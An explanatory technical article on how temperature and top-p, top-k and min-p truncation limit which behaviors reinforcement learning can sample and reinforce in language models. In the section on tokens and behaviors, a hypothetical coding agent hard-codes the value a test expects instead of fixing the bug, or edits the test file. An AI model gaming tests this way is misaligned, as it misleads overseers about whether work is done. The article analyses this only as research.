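# Sampling temperature and top-p truncation as limits on what reinforcement learning can reinforce in language models

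## How a language model's responses are sampled and reinforced

Reinforcement learning is a stage of a language model's training in which the model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a program that checks a mathematical answer, a suite of software tests, or a second model trained on human preferences. An engineer chooses the settings of the sampler that draws responses from the model. The best-known settings are temperature and a truncation rule such as top-p.

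Temperature and top-p mostly affect how varied or careful the text reads in a chat product, but in training they also determine which text is available to be scored.

### From logits to a sampled token

A token is the unit of text a model works with: a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the arithmetic of a single step. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Writing z(v) for the logit of token v, and summing over every token u in the vocabulary:

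p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

The sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the longer text, and the process repeats until the sampler draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. One complete response is called a rollout. For an agent that calls tools between stretches of text, a rollout is the whole episode. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token in a given context.

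As a running example, suppose that at some point in a response the policy gives five possible next tokens these probabilities: A 0.90, B 0.06, C 0.03, D 0.008 and E 0.002. Real vocabularies are far larger, but the arithmetic is the same.

Temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax:

p(v; T) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At T = 2, the probability of A drops to 0.632 and that of C rises to 0.115. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. At T = 0.5, the probability of A is 0.994 and that of E is about five in a million. No positive temperature reduces a nonzero probability to zero, so temperature changes how often tokens appear but not the support, which is the set of tokens with nonzero probability.

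Truncation changes the support. It keeps some set K of tokens, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales what remains. If Z is the kept mass, meaning the total probability of the tokens in K, the sampler draws from

q(v) = p(v)/Z for v in K, and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

The common rules differ only in how they pick K:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the nucleus, the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
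- Min-p keeps every token with p(v) ≥ m × p(top), where p(top) is the probability of the most likely token and m is a number the user sets.

With top-p set to 0.95, A's probability of 0.90 is too low on its own, but A and B together reach 0.96. The sampler keeps those two, divides their probabilities by 0.96, and draws A with probability 0.9375 and B with probability 0.0625. C is now a cut token, which the sampler will never draw even though the policy still gives it a probability of 0.03.

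| Setting | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| T = 2, no truncation | 0.632 | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 3 | 0.909 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, min-p 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 2, then top-p 0.95 | 0.651 | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0 |

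*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which proposed min-p, recommends values of m between 0.05 and 0.1. When A has a probability of 0.90, the sampler keeps only A if m is 0.1, because the threshold is 0.09, but keeps both A and B if m is 0.05, which lowers the threshold to 0.045.

The last row shows that temperature and top-p interact. Samplers commonly apply temperature first and then truncate the reshaped distribution, so a higher temperature can keep a token that top-p would otherwise cut. For example, top-p 0.95 cuts C at T = 1 but keeps it at T = 2.

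### Why anyone truncates

Truncation came from efforts to generate readable stories with much weaker models. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) sampled each word from the 10 most likely candidates in a story vocabulary of 104,960. They chose this over beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation, because beam search produced stock phrases and repetition. Unrestricted sampling also worked poorly because it allowed very unlikely words, and the model then had to continue from a kind of mistake that was absent from its training data.

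But a fixed k fits some contexts badly, because the number of reasonable next words can range from one to hundreds. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* so that the number of candidates could vary with the shape of the distribution. They blamed incoherent output on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens that together get too much probability. Even if the tail holds only 1 percent of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage has about an 87 percent chance of containing at least one tail token.

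Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability under the true distribution of the language. Min-p addresses a more practical problem, which is that top-p keeps too many tokens at high temperature. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on grade-school mathematics, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced accuracy from 27.67 to 0.68 percent under top-p and from 30.86 to 18.42 percent under min-p.

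These arguments all concern text that somebody will read. A bad token harms that text, but omitting an unusual good one does little harm because plenty of other good text remains. The tradeoff is different in training, because the optimizer could have reinforced an unusual token that led to a high score.

### One step of training

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe text generation in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is simply the old text with that token added. Nothing in that transition is random. For a model that only writes text, all the chance in the process comes from drawing tokens, and Yang and colleagues accordingly call this sampling the most basic form of exploration in language-model training. (Tools and live websites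 add chance of their own in the case of agents.)

A single sampled token can determine the score of a whole response. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word problem about the price of sports gear. At one position in the response, continuing with "20" led the model to the correct total, 115, while continuing with "30" led it to 105.

One widely used training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A step goes as follows. The sampler produces a group of rollouts for the same prompt, 64 of them per question in the *DeepSeekMath* run. A scorer gives each rollout a reward. The trainer then computes each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it scored than a baseline, here the group's average:

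advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct and get a reward of 1 while the other 6 get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.73 for the correct rollouts and −0.58 for the rest. When the reward depends only on the final outcome, every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, whether or not the token affected the result. If all 8 rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

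If the five-token choice comes at the start of the response, all 64 rollouts include it. With no truncation at T = 1, the expected counts are about 58 draws of A, 4 of B and 2 of C. With top-p 0.95, they are 60, 4 and 0. The two missing C rollouts might have been the best or the worst of the group, but the trainer has no score for them.

Next the trainer changes the policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the rule that this whole family of methods shares: average, over the sampled rollouts, the sum over tokens of

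advantage × gradient of log p(sampled token)

and move the weights in that direction. A positive advantage makes the sampled tokens more likely, a negative one less.

The effect on the logits at a single position has a simple exact form. Write y for the sampled token. Its log-probability is z(y) − log Σ exp(z(u)). Differentiating the first term with respect to z(v) gives 1 if v is the sampled token and 0 if it is not. Differentiating the second gives p(v). So

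∂ log p(y) / ∂ z(v) = 1[v = y] − p(v)

The gradient is the one-hot vector of the sampled token (1 in that token's place, 0 everywhere else) minus the probability vector. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the same proof coordinate by coordinate. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) writes out the resulting update, in which each logit changes by the step size times the advantage times its entry in this difference.

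Suppose the sampler draws B, and the rollout earns an advantage of +1. In units of the step size, and using the full softmax probabilities, B's logit rises by 0.94. The logits of the tokens that weren't drawn also change. A's falls by 0.90, C's by 0.03, D's by 0.008 and E's by 0.002. Because A's logit falls so much further than C's, C's probability rises slightly. A reward for A instead lowers the probabilities of B, C, D and E.

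A negative advantage reverses the sign of every logit's update. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that penalizing a sampled token raises the logits of all the unsampled tokens, each in proportion to its current probability.

The change in C's logit depends on C's current probability, which other token the sampler drew, and how that token's rollout scored. It does not depend on how good a response starting with C would have been, so the logit would change by the same amount whether C began the best response the model could write or the worst.

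(The calculation treats the logits as if the trainer could set them directly. In a real network the gradient carries on into weights that serve every context, so a step taken here also shifts logits elsewhere.)

The updated policy generates the next batch of responses, so the effects of successive updates compound. Zhang and colleagues studied how these updates affect entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Reinforcing a token that already dominates tends to lower entropy, and raising entropy usually requires rewarding a less likely token. In the running example, rewarding A lowers entropy and rewarding B raises it, but the sampler draws A at least nine times in ten. If training raises A's probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the nucleus at top-p 0.95 shrinks to A alone, and B is cut too.

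### Reusing a batch: importance ratios and clipping

Rollouts are expensive to produce, so trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the text. The importance ratio corrects for the difference:

ρ = p(sampled token) under the policy now in training / p(sampled token) under the policy taken to have sampled it

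It starts at 1 for each new batch and drifts as the weights change. Too large a drift makes training unstable, and so GRPO, like the older method it descends from, proximal policy optimization (PPO), maximizes a clipped quantity for each token:

min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

Here clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number. Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the advantage is positive and ρ is above 1 + ε, or when the advantage is negative and ρ is below 1 − ε. A token keeps its full gradient if its probability has moved in the wrong direction, which means down when the advantage is positive or up when it is negative.

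With ε = 0.2, a rewarded B can rise from 0.06 to 0.072 before its gradient vanishes, and a rewarded E from 0.002 to only 0.0024. The upper limit never affects A, because A's probability would have to exceed 1.08. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens most, and Lambert notes that it can keep a model from learning important reasoning steps that start out improbable. A later method, CISPO, caps the ratio as a weight and lets every sampled token keep its gradient. Even ordinary clipping limits only how fast a token's probability can rise, because the ratio returns to 1 with the next batch and a token that keeps earning rewards can keep gaining probability. The *DeepSeekMath* run took a single step per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect.

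The ratio can correct the probabilities of tokens that survive truncation, but it cannot make up for the tokens that truncation removes. The sampler drew B with probability 0.0625, while the policy gives it 0.06, so a weight of 0.96 corrects the difference. (Which of these two numbers a trainer puts in the denominator is a frequent source of error, which a later section discusses.) Truncation removed C, so the batch contains no rollout that passes through C at this point, and there is no reward or advantage to reweight.

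C is a single token in a single context, but the behaviors people care about, such as a new approach to a proof or a trick for exploiting the scorer, span many tokens and may be reachable through several different token sequences. Since training acts on sampled text, what can it do about behavior the sampler never produces?

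## Working out which behaviors a sampler can reach

The trainer cannot reward a behavior that the sampler never produces, although training on other text may still make that behavior more likely, which a later section examines. We can calculate which behaviors are out of reach under given settings, first for single tokens and then for whole responses.

### Which tokens each rule can cut

Top-p stops adding tokens to the nucleus as soon as their total probability reaches p, so the sampler keeps a token if and only if the tokens ranked above it add up to less than p. The tokens outside the nucleus add up to at most 1 − p, so no cut token can have a probability above 1 − p. With top-p 0.95, the sampler always keeps a token with a probability of 0.06, but whether it keeps one with a probability of 0.03 depends on the tokens ranked above it. In the running example, the sampler cuts C, which has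 a probability of 0.03, because A and B already add up to 0.96. If the tokens ranked above C added up to only 0.90, the sampler would keep C at the same probability.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, so a cut token is no more probable than any of them. These k + 1 probabilities sum to at most 1, so the cut token's probability is at most 1/(k + 1), or just under 0.02 for k = 50. Below this limit, whether a token is kept depends only on its rank. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, top-k with k = 50 still keeps dozens of tokens that have almost no chance of being drawn.

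Min-p is already defined as a test on a single token's probability, so it needs no derivation. Its threshold is proportional to the top token's probability. With m = 0.1, the threshold is 0.09 in the running example and 0.02 where the top token has a probability of 0.20.

| Rule | A token survives if | Highest probability a cut token can have |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p | the tokens ranked above it total less than p | 1 − p (0.05 at top-p 0.95) |
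| Top-k | fewer than k tokens rank above it | 1/(k + 1) (about 0.02 at k = 50) |
| Min-p | its probability is at least m × p(top) | just under m × p(top) |

These tests apply to the probabilities as the truncation rule receives them. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the widely used text-generation packages HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature before truncating, while llama.cpp truncates first by default.

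The limits describe the worst case and give little indication of how many tokens usually survive truncation. Roush and colleagues counted the surviving tokens at every step while ten models generated long texts at T = 1. The median was about 50 for top-k 50, 2 for top-p 0.9 and 1 for min-p 0.1, which means that min-p left only one token at half or more of the steps.

### Positions that leave no choice

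Top-p sampling becomes deterministic wherever the model is confident enough. At top-p 0.95, a token with a probability of 0.95 or more is the only one in the nucleus, so the sampler always draws it. Every rollout that reaches that context continues with the same token, however many rollouts the group has. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) trained with top-p 0.95 at T = 1 and no top-k limit.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated at T = 1 while working through problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64 percent of them, which means the top token had a probability above e^(−0.01), or about 0.99. This follows because entropy is the average of −log p(v) over the tokens the model might draw, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term, −log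 p(top).

So top-p 0.99 would have left no choice at about half of the positions. The share at top-p 0.95 must be higher, because it also includes positions where the top token has a probability between 0.95 and 0.99. The same paper reports that the most uncertain 20 percent of tokens had an entropy above 0.672. A position with that much entropy could have a top token at 0.95 only if the remaining 5 percent were spread over about 13,000 tokens or more, which would be a very unusual distribution. The share of positions with no choice at top-p 0.95 is therefore roughly between a half and four fifths, for one model on one kind of problem.

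Other papers also report low entropy for most tokens. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) pooled seven models' answers to three sets of mathematics problems and found that the distribution of token entropy peaked near zero. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the least uncertain 60 percent of tokens contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined the 0.95 threshold directly, but only in sample passages shown token by token. The starting model usually had a few candidates inside the threshold, while after GRPO many positions had only one. Across the models they compared, the third-ranked token had a probability below 0.05 in more than 95 percent of cases. The 1 − p rule therefore almost never guarantees that a token ranked third or lower survives at top-p 0.95.

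Most of these forced positions matter little. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the lowest-entropy tokens were mainly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions, while the highest-entropy tokens included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can change the direction of an argument. But some low-entropy positions matter a good deal, such as the first word of a response.

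### From tokens to behaviors

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so a response has probability zero if truncation cuts any of its tokens. A behavior is the set of all responses that an observer would count as instances of it, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. Truncation therefore excludes a behavior only if every response in the set contains at least one cut token.

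In a hypothetical example, a coding agent has to repair a function that fails a test, and the behavior of interest is writing a special case that returns the value the test expects instead of fixing the bug. The agent can begin the special case with the token "if" at either of two points.

- At the first line of its first edit, "if" has a probability of 0.02, and the tokens ranked above it total 0.96. Top-p 0.95 cuts it.
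- In one episode out of five, the first edit fails and the agent starts a second. In this new context "if" has a probability of 0.06, which is too high for top-p 0.95 to cut. With a kept mass of 0.96, the sampler draws it with probability 0.0625.

Suppose that one "if" in ten leads to the special case, while the others begin a legitimate condition, and that truncation changes none of the later steps. Without truncation, the first entry contributes 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 and the second 0.2 × 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.0012, for a total of about 1 episode in 310. With top-p 0.95, the first contributes nothing and the second 0.2 × 0.0625 × 0.1 = 0.00125, or 1 in 800. Truncation makes the special case less common, but training episodes will still include it. If the probability of "if" in the second context were only 0.03, and the sampler cut it there too, the special case would never be sampled, provided that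 these two entries were the only ways to reach it.

That proviso is hard to establish because the agent could also write a lookup table, put the condition at the end of a line, or edit the test file. An agent has more ways to reach a behavior than a single response does because, as Hydari and Iqbal describe, each tool call returns an observation that becomes part of the context for the next round. The sampler doesn't have to draw the words in an error message or a source file, yet they can make a previously improbable token likely. A behavior is reachable if even one path to it survives, so proving that it is unreachable requires ruling out every path.

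*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily models reproduce memorized text, and its methods can also be used to work out which behaviors a sampler can reach. If a path can be written down, running the model once over the finished text gives the probability of every token in it. Applying the truncation rule at each position then shows whether the path survives and how likely it is. For a behavior with too many paths to list, the paper uses a search that extends only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and uses only tokens that the sampler keeps. Adding up the probabilities of the matching results gives a guaranteed minimum for the behavior's total probability. In one case where the true figure was about 1 percent, the search recovered 89.4 percent of what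 10,000 samples had found, using about as much computation as 20 samples.

This search works best on memorized text, whose continuations are very probable at nearly every step. If it gives a minimum probability of zero, the behavior may still be reachable, because the search may have dropped the relevant paths early. With any method, the result applies only to the checkpoint tested, because the probabilities change during training.

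### The narrowest step is often the first

In the invented example, whether the response writes the special case depends on the token "if". An entry token is a token like this one, where a response first leaves its default course toward a particular behavior. Entry tokens deserve the closest look because later steps tend to be easier. Once the context contains the start of a special case, the rest is a natural continuation.

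*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives some evidence that a few opening tokens can substantially affect accuracy. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning by measuring their next-token distributions on the same mathematical solutions, which differed most at the first two positions. Supplying the opening to the model without reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to the level that ordinary training reached after about 100 steps for an Olmo model and 50 for a Qwen model.

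An entry token can also be very improbable even when it leads to good answers. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its answers to grade-school mathematics problems with each of its 20 most likely first tokens. At T = 1, the top-ranked token had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth had 0.000013, a ratio of about 50,000. Answers that began with the twentieth token were correct 85.41 percent of the time, compared with 87.69 percent for the first. The answers also differed in meaning, even when compared without their first tokens.

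Top-k with k = 50 keeps that twentieth word. Top-p 0.95 would keep a word that improbable only if it and the tokens no likelier than it together held more than 5 percent of the probability, which would take more than 3,800 such tokens. In practice, top-p removes it. Here the removal only reduces variety, since the model can still reach correct answers through the common openings, but a strategy that the model rarely uses except after an unusual opening could disappear with that opening.

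### A true zero and a very small chance

Leaving a behavior reachable doesn't mean that a run will ever see it. If a behavior has probability q in each rollout, the expected number of appearances in N independent rollouts is qN, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If a behavior has a probability q of 1 in 10,000 of appearing in each sample, the expected number of appearances in N = 100,000 samples is 10, and the chance of at least one is 99.995 percent. If the behavior can begin with only one token and the sampler cuts that token, q is 0 and the expected number is 0 for any N.

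| Chance per rollout (q) | Chance of at least one in 64 rollouts | Expected number in 100,000 | Chance of at least one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.64% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0064% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A behavior is practically reachable if qN is at least 1, where q is its probability per rollout and N is the number of rollouts in the run where it could appear. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, sampled 16 responses to each of 256 prompts per iteration for 544 iterations, or about 2.2 million rollouts. A general habit that could appear on any prompt is practically reachable in that run even if its probability is one in a million. But the run drew on 30,712 prompts, so a trick that works on only one of them gets about 73 rollouts on average and needs a probability above 1 percent to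 be expected once.

The same formula applies to a single position. Peng and colleagues use it to calculate the expected number of different next tokens in a group of rollouts, by adding up each token's chance of appearing at least once. For the five tokens of the running example and 64 rollouts, this number is 3.4 without truncation and just under 2 with top-p 0.95. Of the three tokens that top-p removes, C would have appeared in 86 percent of groups, D in 40 percent and E in 12 percent. Removing a token can therefore have a large or slight effect, depending on how often it would have appeared. In Kim and No's data, a group of 8 rollouts at T = 1 has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the twentieth-ranked opening word, even without truncation.

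Sampling alone cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a small one, so proving that a behavior is unreachable requires examining the sampler's rules for excluding tokens. Cooper and colleagues calculate that it takes about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behavior at least once if its probability is 1 percent. By the same arithmetic, if a behavior never appears in 100,000 samples, its probability is unlikely to be above 3 in 100,000. A much rarer behavior could still appear in a longer run.

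(Even an untruncated sampler has a floor of sorts, because computers draw random numbers with finite precision. One common way to sample is to add random noise to each token's log-probability and take the highest total. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) showed that 32-bit arithmetic caps this noise, so a token that is far enough behind cannot win. The cap visibly distorted the text of the diffusion models in that work, which fill in many masked words instead of writing from left to right. For the standard sampling function in PyTorch, the software library on which most language models run, the effect looks negligible: *GRAFT* (2026) made 400,000 draws from an artificial distribution and recovered 0.993 of the true probability in the tail, with a margin of 0.011. A test of that size cannot detect a cutoff at one in a billion, but a run with a few million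 rollouts would hardly notice such a cutoff either.)

### Why most long samples fail and most behaviors survive

Small cuts add up quickly over a long response. Suppose that truncation keeps an average of 99 percent of the probability at each step. Take a sample of 1,000 tokens drawn without truncation, and ask how likely it is that every one of its tokens would have survived. If each step has the same kept mass, or if the kept masses are independent from one step to the next, the answer is

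0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

Only about 4 in 100,000 of the untruncated samples contain no cut token.

The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that half of the prompts are easy, with a kept mass of 0.999 at every step, and half are hard, with 0.981. The average is still 0.99, but 37 percent of the samples on easy prompts survive truncation and practically none on hard prompts do, so 18 percent survive overall. Real responses vary in this way because a model's uncertainty at one step often continues at the next. The figure of 4 in 100,000 is best treated as an illustration of how fast the product shrinks.

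Truncation removes nearly every exact sequence of words a model can produce, but many of the model's behaviors can remain. The surviving responses take over the lost probability. If the kept mass is 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps, each surviving response becomes about 23,000 times as likely as before. If one in ten solutions sampled without truncation is a proof by induction, and inductive proofs contain no more cut tokens than other proofs, then one in ten solutions sampled with truncation will also be a proof by induction.

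Truncation still leaves a very large number of possible responses. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) describes the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. Top-k prunes the tree to k branches at each point, leaving k^n paths of length n. Even if truncation left a choice of two tokens at only 100 of the 1,000 positions in a response, and no choice elsewhere, there would be 2^100, or about 10^30, possible responses. A typical sample that truncation rules out has a close variant among the remaining responses, with the same meaning but a common word in place of the rare one.

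Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 2 70B with 50-token extracts from *The Great Gatsby* and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50 tokens of the book, under top-k sampling with k = 40. For 1,289 of the passages, the exact continuation had a probability of zero, but versions within five token edits of it had a combined probability of at least 0.001, and in some cases above 0.85. Many of the edits were trivial, such as a space after a dash. Someone who tested only the exact text would have concluded that the model could not produce these passages, including some that it would usually recite almost word for word.

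*Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions where a model trained with reinforcement learning differed most from its base model, and measured how much probability the base model had given to the trained model's top token. In a run using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, about 5 percent of these tokens had a base-model probability below 0.01. In a second run, the share was close to zero. A rule that cut only tokens below 0.01 would therefore have kept almost all the tokens these runs promoted. However, top-p 0.95 can cut tokens with probabilities as high as 0.05. A run can also promote only the tokens it samples, so the result gives little evidence about how useful rarer tokens might have been.

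The behaviors most at risk are those that depend on a specific rare token, such as an exact password or a call to a tool whose name the model almost never writes, because no similar token can take its place. A behavior that needs several unlikely tokens in a row is barely reachable even without truncation, since five tokens with a probability of 0.01 each have a joint probability of one in ten billion. Truncation makes the most difference to behaviors that need one token with a probability of perhaps 1 to 5 percent, followed by tokens the model is likely to produce, because an untruncated run would have sampled them many times.

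## Choosing the rollout temperature

The calculations so far mostly assume a temperature of 1. A higher temperature changes the token probabilities at every position of every response. This can make a rare behavior likely enough to appear during a run, but it can also fill the run with text that earns no reward.

### What temperature does to the odds

When we divide one token's probability by another's, the softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

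p(v; T) / p(w; T) = exp((z(v) − z(w))/T) = (p(v)/p(w))^(1/T)

Temperature raises the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T, which leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. In the running example, A is 450 times as likely as E at T = 1, about 163 times as likely at T = 1.2 and 21 times as likely at T = 2.

Without truncation, raising the temperature changes only how often a model samples each token, not which ones it can sample. The rarest tokens gain most in proportion. Going from T = 1 to T = 1.2 multiplies the probability of B by 1.5, of C by 1.6 and of E by 2.6.

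Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, prove that raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution. With β = 1/T, they derive

dH/dβ = −β × (variance of the logits under p(·; T))

A variance cannot be negative, so raising β never increases entropy, which means raising T never decreases it. The variance is close to zero at positions where one token has nearly all the probability, so a small increase in temperature adds little entropy there.

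### Temperature before or after truncation

If the sampler truncates after applying temperature, a higher temperature enlarges the support, and a temperature well below the T = 2 of the earlier example is enough. At T = 1.2 the five probabilities become 0.841, 0.088, 0.049, 0.016 and 0.005. A and B total 0.929, which is short of 0.95, so top-p 0.95 keeps C and draws it with probability 0.0505. A group of 64 rollouts would include about three draws of C, compared with none at T = 1. Top-p keeps C from a temperature of about 1.07 upward. Lowering the temperature shrinks the support. At T = 0.6, A alone has 0.985 of the probability, and top-p 0.95 cuts everything else.

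If the sampler truncates first, top-p acts on the original distribution and removes C, D and E. Temperature then changes only the probabilities of A and B, which become 0.905 and 0.095 at T = 1.2, while C stays at zero at any temperature.

Min-p keeps a token v if p(v)/p(top) is at least m. Temperature raises that ratio to the power 1/T, so applying min-p after temperature keeps the same tokens as applying it to the original distribution with a threshold of m^T. With m = 0.1, the equivalent threshold is 0.01 at T = 2 and 0.063 at T = 1.2. The threshold at T = 1.2 is just low enough to keep B, which min-p 0.1 cuts at T = 1.

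Top-k keeps the same tokens whether temperature is applied before or after truncation, as La Rosa (2026) notes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, because temperature doesn't change the ranking. La Rosa also reversed the order for top-p and min-p, which changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. But average accuracy is a poor test of whether one rare token is back in the support. Judging whether a run could reach a behavior therefore requires knowing which order its sampler used.

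### Several rare tokens, and all the other tokens

Raising the temperature makes each rare token more likely, and these gains multiply when a behavior needs several of them. Suppose that at each of five positions, the needed token has a probability of 0.01 at T = 1 and a single alternative has 0.99. At T = 1.2, the needed token's probability rises to 0.021, and the chance of drawing all five rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 230 million. A run of 2 million rollouts would still be very unlikely to produce the sequence. At T = 2, the chance is about 1 in 160,000, and the same run would produce the sequence about a dozen times.

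Most of those rollouts would be useless, though, because the temperature also applies to every other token. Suppose a response has 1,000 other tokens, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the response at T = 1. The table combines the two effects, treating each position as a choice between two tokens.

| T | Responses with no ruinous token | One rare token, response intact | Five rare tokens, response intact |
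|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in 110 | 1 in 11 billion |
| 1.2 | 63% | 1 in 75 | 1 in 370 million |
| 1.5 | 12% | 1 in 190 | 1 in 49 million |
| 2 | 0.005% | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 3.3 billion |

Of these four temperatures, 1.2 is best for the behavior with one rare token and 1.5 for the behavior with five. Changing the invented inputs would change the exact figures, but not the rise and fall. The example also understates the harm from high temperatures, because it assumes that only one token can ruin a response. If 10,000 equally unlikely tokens shared that token's probability of 1 in 10,000, T = 1.2 would raise their total to about 1 in 465, and only 12 percent of responses would stay intact.

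La Rosa measured how much this varies between real models by running thirteen open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, without truncation, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Between 0.7 and 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro and the other seven lost at most 10. In those six, the share of responses that ran into the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of finished but wrong answers did not rise. The higher temperature therefore reduced accuracy mostly by keeping responses from reaching an answer.

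Fragility depends on training as well as the base model. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and Hermes-3, which another team trained from the same base, lost 19. Each test had only 50 questions, and La Rosa switched off the models' long-reasoning mode, so the exact figures may not carry over to training runs with very long responses.

### Training at one temperature

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) compared temperatures at two stages of a long training program at NVIDIA. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned long-form reasoning from a larger model. Early in the program, training at T = 0.6 became unstable, and both the reward and the AIME 2024 score fell. Training at T = 1.2 started with lower rewards but improved steadily and overtook the T = 0.6 run. When the comparison was repeated much later, with the model already strong, the higher temperature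 again gave better reward growth and steadier validation scores.

*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller differences for two Qwen3 base models trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. At T = 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 27.72, 28.88 and 29.36 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 37.63, 38.50 and 39.60 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model. On one benchmark, AMC23, the smaller model did best at 1.0. Each model was evaluated at its training temperature, so these figures combine the temperature's effect on learning with its direct effect on test accuracy.

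ByteDance Seed's *Seed's Open-Source RL Recipe Makes 4B Model Rival 235B on Math Reasoning* presents Polaris, a training recipe whose developers measured accuracy and diversity across a range of temperatures. They judged T = 1.0 much too high for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and slightly low for Qwen3 models, and found too little diversity in both at 0.6. However, Liu and colleagues successfully trained a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model at 1.2.

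The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the Polaris developers measured the quality and variety of a model's responses at each temperature, while Liu and colleagues measured what happened after training on them. A model can learn more from rollouts that are less accurate on average. Liu and colleagues reported results only for 0.6 and 1.2, so a temperature such as 0.9 might have done better than both. Their main recipe also included other measures to keep the policy from narrowing, such as a looser upper clipping limit and a penalty for moving far from a reference model. They warn that their finding may not transfer to other models.

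### Why heat alone doesn't keep the policy diverse

Liu and colleagues found that sampling at a high temperature delayed the collapse of the policy's entropy during training but did not prevent it. Entropy started higher and then declined steadily. In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and entropy kept falling at both high and low temperatures.

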